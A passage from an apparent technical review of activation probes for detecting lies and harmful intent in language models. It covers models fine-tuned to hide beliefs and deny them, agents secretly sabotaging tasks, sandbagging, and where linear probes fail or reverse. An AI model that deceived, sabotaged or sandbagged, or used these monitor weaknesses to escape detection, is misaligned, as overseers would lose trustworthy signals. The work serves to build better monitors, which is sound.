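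On the ten original datasets, picking the best of the sixteen probes for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797. That figure is optimistic because the choice used the test labels. A single probe chosen on separate examples reached 0.721.

Liars' Bench, the collection of lies and honest replies from open models, is a harder test. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on examples in the benchmark's style, plus 1,000 from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested the probes on four parts of Liars' Bench. The table gives AUROCs for probes placed two-thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The last column is for probes trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half.

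| Lie | Logistic regression trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows hazardous information | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because the probes in the last column read the model's activations after a follow-up question, not during the reply. Models other than Mistral also show the reversal in the last row. Moustafa and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B in the original Liars' Bench results and found a milder reversal, 0.35, in Gemma 2 27B.

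*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* tested small neural probes on four models of 24 to 72 billion parameters. None of the three types of lie used for training worked best everywhere, and training on a mix of all three was never the best choice. On new types of lie, larger probes did better, but access to more of a model's layers did not always help.

Probes transfer much more easily between topics. *Rift* (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B with lies about one subject, such as geography, and tested them on another, such as science. All six combinations gave an AUROC of 1.000. But every subject used the same prompt template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probes may have learned the template.

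### Lies that contradict verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues wanted better evidence that the model believed the opposite of what it told the user. They began with trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then used 64 prompts to make it lie. Across 31 open models, median balanced accuracy was 0.84 for the Pluto-style probe and 0.82 for their own probe, which reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?"

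For a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned models to hold a hidden belief or follow a hidden policy and deny it. One model believed that the user was female. It used the feminine form when translating "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On questions unlike the training data, the models trained to hold a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% or 78% of cases, depending on the base model. The researchers discarded replies whose written reasoning showed no sign of the belief.

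Both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75 on these denials. On the prompted lies, with the same base models, the Pluto-style probe had an AUROC of 0.91 and the "Did you lie?" probe had 0.87.

Cooney and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning was responsible by giving an unmodified model the gender belief in its system prompt. The Pluto-style probe still scored only 0.68, so it detects this kind of lie poorly even without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe scored between 0.90 and 0.93, so its lower scores on the fine-tuned gender models probably come from the fine-tuning.

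In October 2026, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported much better results on seven of these fine-tuned models in *Telling FIBS*. Their training set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Each label records whether the last reply contradicts a well-known fact or something established earlier in the transcript. In most transcripts, a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" follows an honest or dishonest reply. The set includes both "yes" and "no" answers after each kind of reply, so the word "yes" can't predict the label. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

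Only the simplest of the four types of probe tested is linear. It averages the outputs of linear probes at several layers. The most complex is a small neural network that reads many layers and tokens together.

One set of tests used AI agents that had a normal task and, in some runs, a hidden instruction to sabotage that task or otherwise go beyond it. The probes had to distinguish steps taken after the agent began its hidden task from earlier steps and from steps in honest runs. The earlier steps are a useful control because the agent already has the hidden instruction by then. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena scenarios and 0.980 on the BashArena scenarios, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agents' visible actions.

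The comparison gives the probes an advantage because the text monitors did not see the agent's system prompt, whereas the activations came from an agent that had been given its hidden task. The linear probe also fell behind on the largest model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scoring 0.89 in SHADE-Arena while the two most complex probes scored 0.98.

In another test, researchers asked fine-tuned models about hidden goals, some of which the models had and some of which they didn't. The models denied both, so the visible text could not show which denials were lies. With the models' written reasoning removed, the most complex probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two gender models, and 0.63 on one trained to do badly at maths. This is strong evidence that activations can reveal a lie that the visible text does not. But the researchers kept only lies that a monitor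 could identify from the reasoning, which probably excluded harder cases.

The linear probe succeeded on a related test in which six models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, sometimes truthfully and sometimes with false official positions. All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The true and false answers differ in content, so this result is weaker evidence that the probes detect the models' beliefs.

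### Harmful intent

Probes for harmful requests show the same gap between familiar and new data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained linear classifiers on the last token of harmful and harmless prompts, using models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets.

Probes trained on the ForbiddenQuestions dataset caught between 0% and 7.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and those trained on BeaverTails caught between 10.5% and 30.5%. They flagged between 4.8% and 20.8% of the harmless prompts in Dolly.

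These figures use a fixed threshold, so a shift in all the scores could explain some of the misses. If harmful and harmless scores are normal with equal spread, the two rates imply

AUROC = Φ([Φ⁻¹(recall) − Φ⁻¹(false positive rate)]/√2).

This estimate gives AUROCs between 0.23 and 0.73 for separating harmful prompts in another collection, AdvBench, from harmless ones in Dolly. Changing the threshold would therefore not make most of these probes work well. The estimate is rough, especially where recall is close to zero.

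Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful part of each request with something innocent, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still flagged 79% of the altered AdvBench prompts. When the researchers reworded the same innocent requests, it flagged only 4%. This probe's output depended more on the form of the request than on its meaning.

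Single words also caused false alarms. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of safe questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets. When prompted directly, the language models classified at least 96.5% of harmful prompts as harmful, so they could distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones where the probes failed to.

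The newer probes from He and colleagues and from Kramár and colleagues are more useful in practice, but their results don't establish what the probes detect. Testing them on requests with the harmful part replaced would show how much they still rely on the form of the request.

### When the labels are wrong

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers still lack the clear examples of strategic deception needed to evaluate a detector.

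Role-play is one reason. In a MASK prompt, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a breached facility, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When asked who had probably written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. The question may have made the model suspicious. Still, if it treated the scene as fiction from the start, its false answer may not have been an attempt to deceive.

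A wrong answer can also be an open refusal. In an early version of one Liars' Bench test, the user asked for a single letter and said that the correct one would help make a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Labeling the response by its letter alone would count this as deception.

A model sometimes states its intention to deceive in its written reasoning, which can be enough to label those cases. But labelling every case this way would mark unstated deception as honest. A probe could then get a high AUROC by detecting words about deceiving.

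Fine-tuning a model to lie doesn't guarantee that it is lying either, since it may learn to produce the false statement by reflex or come to believe it. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One earlier model, trained to believe that the user was female, assumed the user was male in 23% of relevant tests.

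Whether a denial is a lie can depend on the rest of the prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. Their probe separated the model's false denials to business customers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. For free users, the AUROC was 0.75, and the probe detected only 2% of the supposed lies at a 2% false positive rate. The model may not have believed it had this goal when talking to free users, in which case those denials were sincere.

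We can calculate how much random label errors matter. Suppose a share e₁ of the examples labelled deceptive are really honest, and a share e₀ of those labelled honest are really deceptive. If both labels in a pair are wrong, the correct ranking counts as a mistake. If only one is wrong, both examples belong to the same true class, and the ranking is a coin toss. So, provided the errors are unrelated to the probe's scores within each true class,

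measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − e₀ − e₁)(true AUROC − 0.5).

Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the Liars' Bench questions about hazardous knowledge. It disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If each disagreement meant a reversed label, a perfect probe would score only 0.765. Not every disagreement means a reversed label, because a model can believe a wrong answer. Label errors could still explain much of why probes trained on this kind of lie scored only 0.75 to 0.82 in Moustafa and colleagues' tests.

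Random label errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, but they can't push it below 0.5 unless the error rates for the two classes, e₀ and e₁, add up to more than 1. Systematic errors can push it below 0.5. For example, the measured ranking could reverse if a dataset labels sincere role-play as lying and the probe gives role-play low scores.

A probe might not work even with correct labels. Smith and colleagues compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program may often play such attacks without representing the concept, because its ordinary search finds each one. A model's deceptive replies might likewise share no internal feature.

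### Telling the causes apart

Each cause of error predicts a different pattern, although one failure can have several causes.

| Cause | Pattern of errors | Test that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Random crosstalk | Errors grow with k/d and occur across all topics; AUROC stays at or above 0.5 | Score matched honest and deceptive replies. Ranking within pairs stays nearly perfect while AUROC over all replies falls, and honest scores spread by about L/√d |
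| Fixed overlap | Errors cluster by topic or style | Add one distractor to honest text and measure the shift. The distractor must be unrelated to the label in the training data |
| Aliasing | AUROC can fall below 0.5 | Test every combination of label and distractor, then retrain with the missing combinations. AUROC should recover |
| Binding | Errors depend on who deceives | Swap the deceiver and keep the topic and wording the same |
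| Missing signal | A probe trained on the target data also fails | Train on many correctly labelled target examples. If a nonlinear probe succeeds, only linear accessibility is missing |
| Wrong labels | Good detectors of different kinds disagree with the same labels | Relabel examples from separate evidence about the model's beliefs, without seeing the probe's scores |

Wrong labels can make a target-trained probe fail even if the activations contain the signal, so researchers should check the labels before concluding that the signal is missing. A target-trained probe can also score well without detecting deception. If every lie in a dataset is a denial and every honest reply is an admission, a probe that only detects the word "no" will appear to detect lies very well.

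Fixed overlap and aliasing both make a probe respond to something other than deception. Under aliasing, the distractor predicts the label in the training data, so using it lowers the probe's training loss. With fixed overlap, the probe responds to the distractor only because the distractor's direction is similar to that of deception, which can happen even if the distractor never varied in training.

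### Explaining the reported failures

The table applies these tests to six published failures. Apart from Wang and colleagues' false alarm rate, the results are AUROCs.

| Failure | Result | Excluded or unlikely | Still possible | Missing measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moustafa and colleagues: denying hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | Random crosstalk, random label errors | Aliasing, fixed overlap, systematic label errors | Scores for sincere denials and false admissions |
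| *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*: lies under pressure | 0.374 | Random crosstalk, random label errors | Aliasing, fixed overlap, systematic label errors | Effect of the role separately from truth |
| Yoo and Skapars: sandbagging | 0.606 | Missing signal as the main cause | Fixed overlap, aliasing, too few training examples | Scores by topic; a larger training set |
| Cooney and colleagues: hidden beliefs | 0.75 | Missing signal in most models; random crosstalk unlikely | Fixed overlap, aliasing, some wrong labels | Linear probes trained on the same denials |
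| Wang and colleagues: harmless prompts in a harmful format | 79% flagged | Random crosstalk | Aliasing with format, missing signal | A probe trained on harmful prompts and their harmless versions |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues: hidden maths sandbagging | 0.63 | Random crosstalk | Wrong labels, missing signal | Evidence of belief at the time of the denial |

Binding is missing from the table because none of these tests changed who was deceiving while keeping everything else the same. Binding alone is unlikely to explain the AUROC of 0.13, because the binding model with independent role vectors predicts a value close to 0.5 when the assistant's role changes, not a strong reversal.

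The denials of hazardous knowledge are the clearest case of a wrong direction. Moustafa and colleagues also trained a probe on activations from the follow-up question using other kinds of lies, and it scored 0.12 on these denials. A probe trained on the denials themselves, using the same follow-up activations, scored 0.95. The activations therefore contained plenty of information about the label, but the first probe's scores tended to run opposite to it.

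One possible explanation is that most training lies assert something false, whereas these lies deny something true. A probe that had learned to associate lying with asserting a claim would score honest admissions as more deceptive than false denials. Consistent with this, training on omissions gave the best logistic regression results on these denials at both depths tested. Refusal could also explain the result, because a model that falsely denies knowledge may also be declining to help. Testing probes on sincere denials of knowledge and false claims of knowledge would help separate these explanations.

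The score of 0.374 on lies under pressure also suggests a distractor. Probes trained on the individual datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a missing signal can explain at most one of the low scores. In one example, the model is prompted to act as a Boeing spokesperson and play down problems. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes, and the model answers truthfully. The general probe flagged this answer, but a probe trained on overt lies did not.

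A probe that responded to the spokesperson role would give higher scores to both honest and deceptive replies, which would cause false alarms but not a reversal. A reversal requires something that differs between the two kinds of reply. Disobedience could be that difference, since an honest reply here goes against the instruction to protect the company. Von Klinski and colleagues found the same association between honesty and obedience in other probes, but nobody has isolated it on MASK.

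Yoo and Skapars' target-trained probe scored 0.869 on sandbagging, so most of the signal was present. A distractor may not explain all of the loss, because their small training set and GPT-4o labels could also have contributed.

Random crosstalk could produce the AUROC of 0.75 on Cooney and colleagues' fine-tuned models, but only if k were much larger or the deception signal much weaker. For AUROC to fall from 0.91 to 0.75 at the same d and signal strength, k would have to be about four times larger. Short denials seem unlikely to activate four times as many features as the prompted lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes succeeded on most of these models, so the models' activations contained a usable signal, but it may not have been linearly accessible, because the best-documented results come from the nonlinear probe.

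Wang and colleagues' altered prompts had the same length and grammar as the originals, so k should be about the same. Random crosstalk therefore can't explain why false alarms were so frequent with one wording and rare with another. The models could recognise harm when asked, but this doesn't prove that the signal was already present at the last token of the prompt. They may have worked out that the prompt was harmful only after being asked.

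The maths sandbagger is the most ambiguous case. When the prompt included an example of the model deliberately making a mistake, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Reduced random crosstalk probably does not explain this increase, because adding text should not reduce it. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model did not believe it had the goal until it saw the example, which would make the original labels wrong. Alternatively, the model might have had the belief, but in a form that was not active when it answered.

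### Do larger models help?

If k and the strength of deception stay the same, doubling d multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √2, which would raise an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.83. Aliasing would get worse because less random noise makes a reversed ranking more consistent, so an AUROC of 0.13 would fall to about 0.06.

Cooney and colleagues found that both of their probes detected instructed lies better in more capable models. For their four detectors, the rank correlation between balanced accuracy and a general measure of capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. But capability is not the same as width. The Qwen3 family allows a rough comparison by width, because its models' published configurations give d. The predictions below start from the measured result for Qwen3-4B and change only d, assuming that 1% of honest replies exceed the threshold in each model.

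| Model | d | Predicted balanced accuracy, Pluto-style probe | Measured, Pluto-style probe | Measured, "Did you lie?" probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 0.64 (starting point) | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5,120 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Width alone does not determine how well these probes work. The prediction for Qwen3-8B is close, but the narrowest model, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token, has the second-best result on the Pluto-style probe and the best on the other probe. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B have the same width but differ by 0.13 on the Pluto-style probe.

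The pattern is also uneven outside this family. The Pluto-style probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 on Kimi K2.6, one of the largest models tested, and 0.89 on Qwen3.5-4B, one of the smallest.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found more consistent gains. In SHADE-Arena, nearly every probe improved with model size in the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 families, and all did much worse on the smallest model in each family. But in one test of hidden beliefs, a simpler measure, the model's tendency to admit or deny wrongdoing when asked, was also near its maximum on larger models. Larger models may represent more clearly whether they have said something false, which would increase x_D without any change in crosstalk.

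Cooney and colleagues' results support this explanation. A language model that read only the transcript, including the written reasoning, also detected lies better when the lying model was more capable. Lower crosstalk inside the lying model can't directly explain that improvement. More capable models may know more of the answers, more reliably follow instructions to lie, and reason more openly about lying, which would make the labels more accurate and the lies easier to detect.

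For harmful intent, Wang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from larger models. The activation width d doubles from 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B to 8,192 in Llama 3.1 70B. The AUROCs implied by their figures for AdvBench and Dolly fell from 0.73 to 0.53 with BeaverTails as training data, and from 0.65 to 0.23 with ForbiddenQuestions. Reduced crosstalk would have raised these AUROCs. A wider activation also gives a probe more directions to fit, so a probe trained on a small dataset can more easily learn the format of the prompts.

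Larger models probably also represent more features and activate more of them at once. If k grows in proportion to d, the predicted benefit of width disappears. Measuring the effect of width would require comparing models with the same training data and similar capability but different d, and estimating x_D and L in each.

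## Replacing or supplementing the linear readout

A different decoder helps only if the linear readout caused the error. In Jayabahu's game and on Moustafa and colleagues' denials of hazardous knowledge, linear probes worked well once they were trained on the right examples. The earlier errors came from the training data, and a more powerful decoder could have learned the same wrong feature from them. Decoders that estimate and subtract other features can reduce crosstalk and fixed overlap. Decoders that multiply two readings or select tokens can help with binding. Combining probes can reduce errors that differ from one probe to the next, but none of these methods corrects wrong labels.

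### Subtracting the other features

Sparse recovery looks for a small set of features whose directions, each multiplied by a strength, add up to the activation. Matching pursuit, a simple version, scores every known direction against the activation, subtracts the feature with the highest score, and repeats this on what remains. Subtracting a feature also removes its crosstalk from later scores.

Suppose an honest text activates role-play at strength 2 and fiction at strength 1. The deception direction overlaps with role-play by 0.4 and with fiction by 0.3, and role-play and fiction overlap by 0.1. A probe along the deception direction scores 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.1, more than full-strength deception would score alone. Role-play has the highest score, 2.1, so matching pursuit subtracts 2.1 times its direction. This lowers the deception score by 2.1 × 0.4 = 0.84, to 0.26. The table also shows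 the next round and the same steps for a text with deception added at strength 1.

| Text and step | Deception score | Role-play score | Fiction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, at the start | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Honest, role-play subtracted | 0.26 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Honest, fiction also subtracted | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Deceptive, at the start | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Deceptive, role-play subtracted | 1.1 | 0 | 1.25 |
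| Deceptive, fiction also subtracted | 0.73 | −0.13 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the plain probe flags both texts, but after two rounds only the deceptive one is above the threshold. Raising the plain probe's threshold to 1.6 would separate these two texts but miss a deceptive text without role-play or fiction, which scores 1. The deceptive text ends at 0.73 instead of 1 because deception raised the role-play score, so the first subtraction removed some of the deception signal. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a common refinement, re-estimates the strengths of all the chosen features together after each round, which corrects this error once it has picked all three features.

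A trained linear probe could also cancel these two distractors, but not when there are too many distractors for the available dimensions. In the earlier planar example, deception had direction a = (1, 0), and the distractors had directions b = (0.6, 0.8) and c = (0.6, −0.8). Since b + c = 1.2a, the scores of b and c add up to 1.2 times the score of deception for every w. If deception scores above zero, at least one of the distractors scores at least 60% as much. Matching pursuit can handle either distractor alone. If only b is active, b matches the activation best, and subtracting it leaves nothing.

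If b and c are both active at full strength, the activation is exactly 1.2a, and no decoder can distinguish it from deception. Ruling this out for every set of k features requires every set of 2k or fewer directions to be linearly independent. Random directions almost always meet this condition when d is of order k log(m/k).

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) puts the requirement at about 920 dimensions for a million features with 100 active, compared with about 20,000 for a fixed linear map. Both figures are rough because they set unknown constant factors to 1. The linear figure also covers every feature on every input, whereas Vompa's bound of about 4,200 dimensions covers one readout on a typical input.

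Sparse recovery would therefore help against random crosstalk only within a fairly narrow range of active feature counts. At d = 4,096 and full signal strength, a plain probe already works with 100 active features. With 400, its recall at a 1% false positive rate falls to 81%, and the same rough formula says sparse recovery needs about 3,100 dimensions, which might just fit within the 4,096 available. With 1,600, sparse recovery would need about 10,300 dimensions, far more than are available. It can help more against a few strong distractors, as in the example above.

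Adding a bias or an increasing activation function to a linear probe does not have the same effect. If the activation function g is strictly increasing, g(w·a + b) exceeds one threshold exactly when w·a exceeds another. With the threshold adjusted, the probe therefore flags the same inputs as before, and its AUROC doesn't change. Setting negative values to zero can improve estimates of a feature's strength, as in the earlier example of two features sharing one dimension, but a linear probe with a threshold could already detect which of those two features was active.

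*Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues, 2023) compared ten ways to decode random sequences of symbols from one vector in hyperdimensional computing. For larger alphabets, combining sparse optimisation with subtraction raised the best known rate from 0.60 to 1.26 bits per dimension. The main weakness of subtraction is that subtracting a wrong symbol adds noise, so the method subtracts the most confident guesses first.

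Hersche, Opala and colleagues had the same problem with bound pairs in *Decoding Superpositions of Bound Symbols Represented by Distributed Representations*. With 256 dimensions and 12,100 possible pairs, plain subtraction could not reliably decode a bundle of even two pairs. A version that made four guesses at each step and subtracted only the most promising one decoded bundles of eight pairs with over 99% accuracy.

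### Learning the feature directions

These decoders start with a complete list of vectors. For a language model, researchers first have to learn a dictionary of feature directions from its activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used artificial data to test how much having to learn the dictionary matters. They trained on some combinations of features and tested on new ones, since a deception monitor also faces new combinations in an unfamiliar setting.

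With the true dictionary, solving the sparse recovery problem separately for each input worked almost perfectly at every size tested. Sparse autoencoders did badly on the new combinations. Replacing their encoders with the per-input method didn't fix this, because many of the learned directions were wrong. A classical dictionary-learning method found better directions when there were few features, but it also failed when there were many.

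The results on real activations are more encouraging. On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, per-input recovery with a learned dictionary was the only unsupervised method to beat probes on the raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat a standard type of sparse autoencoder on all eight datasets. These were general classification tasks, not tests of deception.

Vompa's autoencoder, IHT-SAE (for iterative hard thresholding), adds a subtraction step. A standard encoder scores each learned feature once and keeps the k features with the highest scores. IHT-SAE reconstructs the activation from those k features, subtracts the reconstruction from the activation, and uses the remainder to adjust all the scores. It then keeps the k highest again. Unlike matching pursuit, it can drop a feature that it selected incorrectly.

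Vompa tested IHT-SAE on artificial data, on the image model CLIP and on Qwen3-4B. The tests on the two models used 32 features per input and measured how much each model's loss rose when the reconstruction replaced its activations.

| Decoder | Added loss, CLIP | Added loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard autoencoder | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 rounds | 0.023 | 0.125 |
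| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 rounds | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On the language model, four rounds made almost no difference and more rounds made the result worse, while matching pursuit reduced the added loss by more than half. Vompa attributes this to the few extremely strong activations in language models, which matching pursuit removes before they can distort the rest. Matching pursuit is therefore the better candidate for a deception monitor. However, Vompa did not test whether either decoder improves deception detection, and a lower loss doesn't show that it does.

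### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

A simpler option is to train an ordinary classifier on a sparse autoencoder's outputs. If one of the autoencoder's learned directions matched deception, the classifier would need few examples and could ignore most distractors. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 learned directions whose average activity differed most between the classes, then fitted a logistic regression to them.

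One study tested whether adding an autoencoder probe to a set of five ordinary methods improved results, each time using the method with the best validation score. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose the autoencoder probe on 14 datasets, and overall results were slightly worse than with the five ordinary methods alone. Adding the probe also gave no meaningful benefit with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes.

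In direct comparisons, autoencoder probes did worse on average than logistic regression on raw activations when some labels were wrong, and often generalised worse to texts that differed from the training texts. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison on 500 concepts in which difference-of-means directions and linear probes also detected concepts better than autoencoder features did.

Absorption is one reason an autoencoder feature can miss examples. Suppose flattery always involves deception in some dataset. An autoencoder could represent a flattering lie with two active features, "deception" and "flattery", but the penalty on activity is lower if the flattery direction includes the deception component and the deception feature stays inactive. The reconstruction is equally good, but a monitor that reads only the deception feature misses every flattering lie. Shi and colleagues give an example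 from Gemma-2-2B, where a feature for words beginning with S does not activate on the word "short", which has its own feature. A classifier can compensate by reading both features, but only if its training data include both flattering lies and other deception.

Autoencoders have been more useful for removing a distractor that a person can recognise. In an experiment called SHIFT, also described by Shi and colleagues, researchers trained a classifier to predict people's professions from data in which gender matched the label perfectly. Someone then read descriptions of the autoencoder features that influenced the classifier and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession.

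On balanced test data, accuracy for the worst-affected group rose from 24.4% to 76.0% on Pythia-70M and from 18.2% to 50.0% on Gemma-2-2B. Removing the same number of random features made almost no difference. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised accuracy to 89.0% and 92.9%, close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. The method corrects aliasing without new labels because the person specifies which feature to ignore. It might work for a deception probe that relies on role-play, but only if the autoencoder has a separate feature for role-play.

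Deception appears in this literature mostly as a candidate feature. An autoencoder trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet learned directions that researchers described as responding to deception and power-seeking. Changing selected features altered the model's output as expected. Shi and colleagues point out that these were chosen examples and that the researchers did not measure how well the features would work in a monitor.

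### The Hyperdimensional Probe

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, translate activations into a code that allows unbinding. Their main task uses analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso". They gave each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 +1s and −1s and encoded this example as the sign of each entry of

DENMARK ∗ KRONE + MEXICO ∗ PESO.

Bronzini and colleagues gave the language model the text without its last word. They took the last token's activations from the upper half of the layers, grouped similar layers into five clusters, and summed the cluster averages. They then trained a neural network with 55 to 71 million weights to turn the result into the code above. To find the answer, they multiplied the network's output by MEXICO and looked for concepts whose cosine with the product was above 0.1.

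On a different sentence pattern, "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to", the Hyperdimensional Probe ranked the correct concept first in 83% of cases on average across six language models, ranging from 69% for GPT-2 to 89% for Llama 3.1-8B. Reading likely next words directly from the models' layers found it in 54%. With shuffled activations, the probe succeeded only 8% of the time, so it needs the information in the activation. It usually found nothing for mathematical analogies, such as those that double a number.

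The test used the same word pairs as the training data, so the network could have learned that Mexico goes with peso and added "peso" after detecting only Mexico and the topic of currency. Shuffling the activations doesn't test for this, because it also removes the information about Mexico. Holding out whole pairs from training would be a better test. High accuracy also doesn't show that language models bind by elementwise multiplication, since the researchers chose the code and trained the network to produce it.

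Bronzini and colleagues also applied the method to 10,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, using bundles of concepts without binding. The trained network got only 70% of the code's entries right, where guessing would give about 50%. The concepts found after Llama 3.1-8B had written its answer were less related to the question than those found before, especially when the answer was wrong. The correlation with answer quality was weak, at 0.2.

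A difference between the decoded concept and the model's output is not evidence of deception. The probe found the correct concept in 87% of analogies, while Llama 4 Scout produced the correct next word in only 8%, often because it was predicting a blank space before the word. Detecting deception with this method would require training codes such as ASSISTANT ∗ DECEPTIVE, which need the same labels as a linear probe. If the labels are aliased with obedience, the network can learn to output DECEPTIVE whenever the model obeys.

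### Reading bound relations

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced propositional probes, which work with the tags that language models seem to use for binding. One set of probes finds names and attributes, such as occupations, at individual tokens. A second step compares the tokens within a small subspace that carries the tags and assigns each attribute to the name that matches it best. The output is a list of statements such as "Greg is a nurse".

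The probes were trained on simple templates but also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. When a planted instruction, a backdoor or gender bias led the model to answer wrongly, the probes' outputs matched the text more closely than the model's answers did. A monitor could use such probes to catch an assistant that contradicts facts in its prompt. Detecting that the assistant is deceptive is harder, because the text may contain no word for deception that could carry a tag. Matching tags may also become less reliable in long texts, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order is a poor guide to which words belong together.

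A quadratic probe can multiply entries of an activation, which also lets it compute the exclusive-or of assertion and belief. Suppose one linear probe, u, reads +1 if the assistant asserts a claim and −1 if it denies it, while another, v, reads +1 if the assistant believes the claim and −1 if it doesn't. The score

−(u·a)(v·a)

is then positive for both kinds of lie and negative for both kinds of honest reply. Crosstalk in either reading enters the product, so the noise is about √2 times that of a single reading when crosstalk is small. Researchers could train u and v separately on assertions and beliefs, without any labelled lies. But v would have to follow the belief when it differs from the assertion, and an aliased truth probe might not.

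This product needs only 8,192 weights at d = 4,096, whereas an unrestricted quadratic probe needs nearly 17 million. Huang and colleagues used a probe with 64 times as many weights as their linear probe, which would be about 262,000 at this width. They tested both probes on identifying which coloured shapes were in an image, and scored each by how much of the gap it closed between the accuracy of always giving the more common answer and perfect accuracy.

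| Probe | Weights relative to linear | Share of gap closed on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, summary token | 1 | 37.4% |
| Quadratic, summary token | 64 | 63.0% |
| Deep network, summary token | 2,953 | 64.4% |
| Attention with quadratic readout, all spatial tokens | Not given | 96.8% |

The quadratic and deep probes did almost as well on new images as on their training images, so they overfit only slightly. But they had 39,200 training images, while the Pluto-style training set has 612 replies. All the probes also received the correct answers for earlier objects on the list, which a deception monitor would not have.

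The attention probe worked by locating the object in question before reading it, and its largest weight almost always fell on the part of the image that contained that object. In a text about the assistant and Alice, a similar probe could avoid mixing up the two agents by giving more weight to tokens about the assistant. It would need a feature, other than order of mention, that marks the assistant's tokens in every role and format.

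Nonlinear probes that combine many tokens have been tested on deception. On Kimi K3, for example, Hollinsworth and colleagues' most complex probe did much better than their linear one. This shows that a more flexible readout can help, but not that it helped by capturing binding, because they didn't swap who was deceiving.

### Combining several probes

Averaging probes reduces errors only to the extent that the probes make different ones. If n probes are equally noisy, with standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two, their average has standard deviation

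σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

For example, a single probe would detect a deception signal of strength 0.3 among 100 active features with 34% recall at a 1% false positive rate. Averaging sixteen such probes would raise recall to nearly 100% if their errors were independent, to 62% if the correlation between errors were 0.5, and to only 38% if it were 0.9.

Linear probes on the same activation share most of its crosstalk. Their average is a linear probe with the average of their weights, so a single linear probe could do the same job. Averaging can still reduce estimation error if the probes come from different training data. Splitting one balanced dataset into equal parts doesn't help difference-of-means probes, because their average is exactly the probe from the full dataset.

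Probes on different layers might make more independent errors. Bronzini and colleagues found correlations of about 0.9 between activations in adjacent layers. If probe errors had the same correlation between every pair of layers, averaging any number of layers could lower the noise by at most 5%. Layers further apart may differ more, but some may carry a weaker signal.

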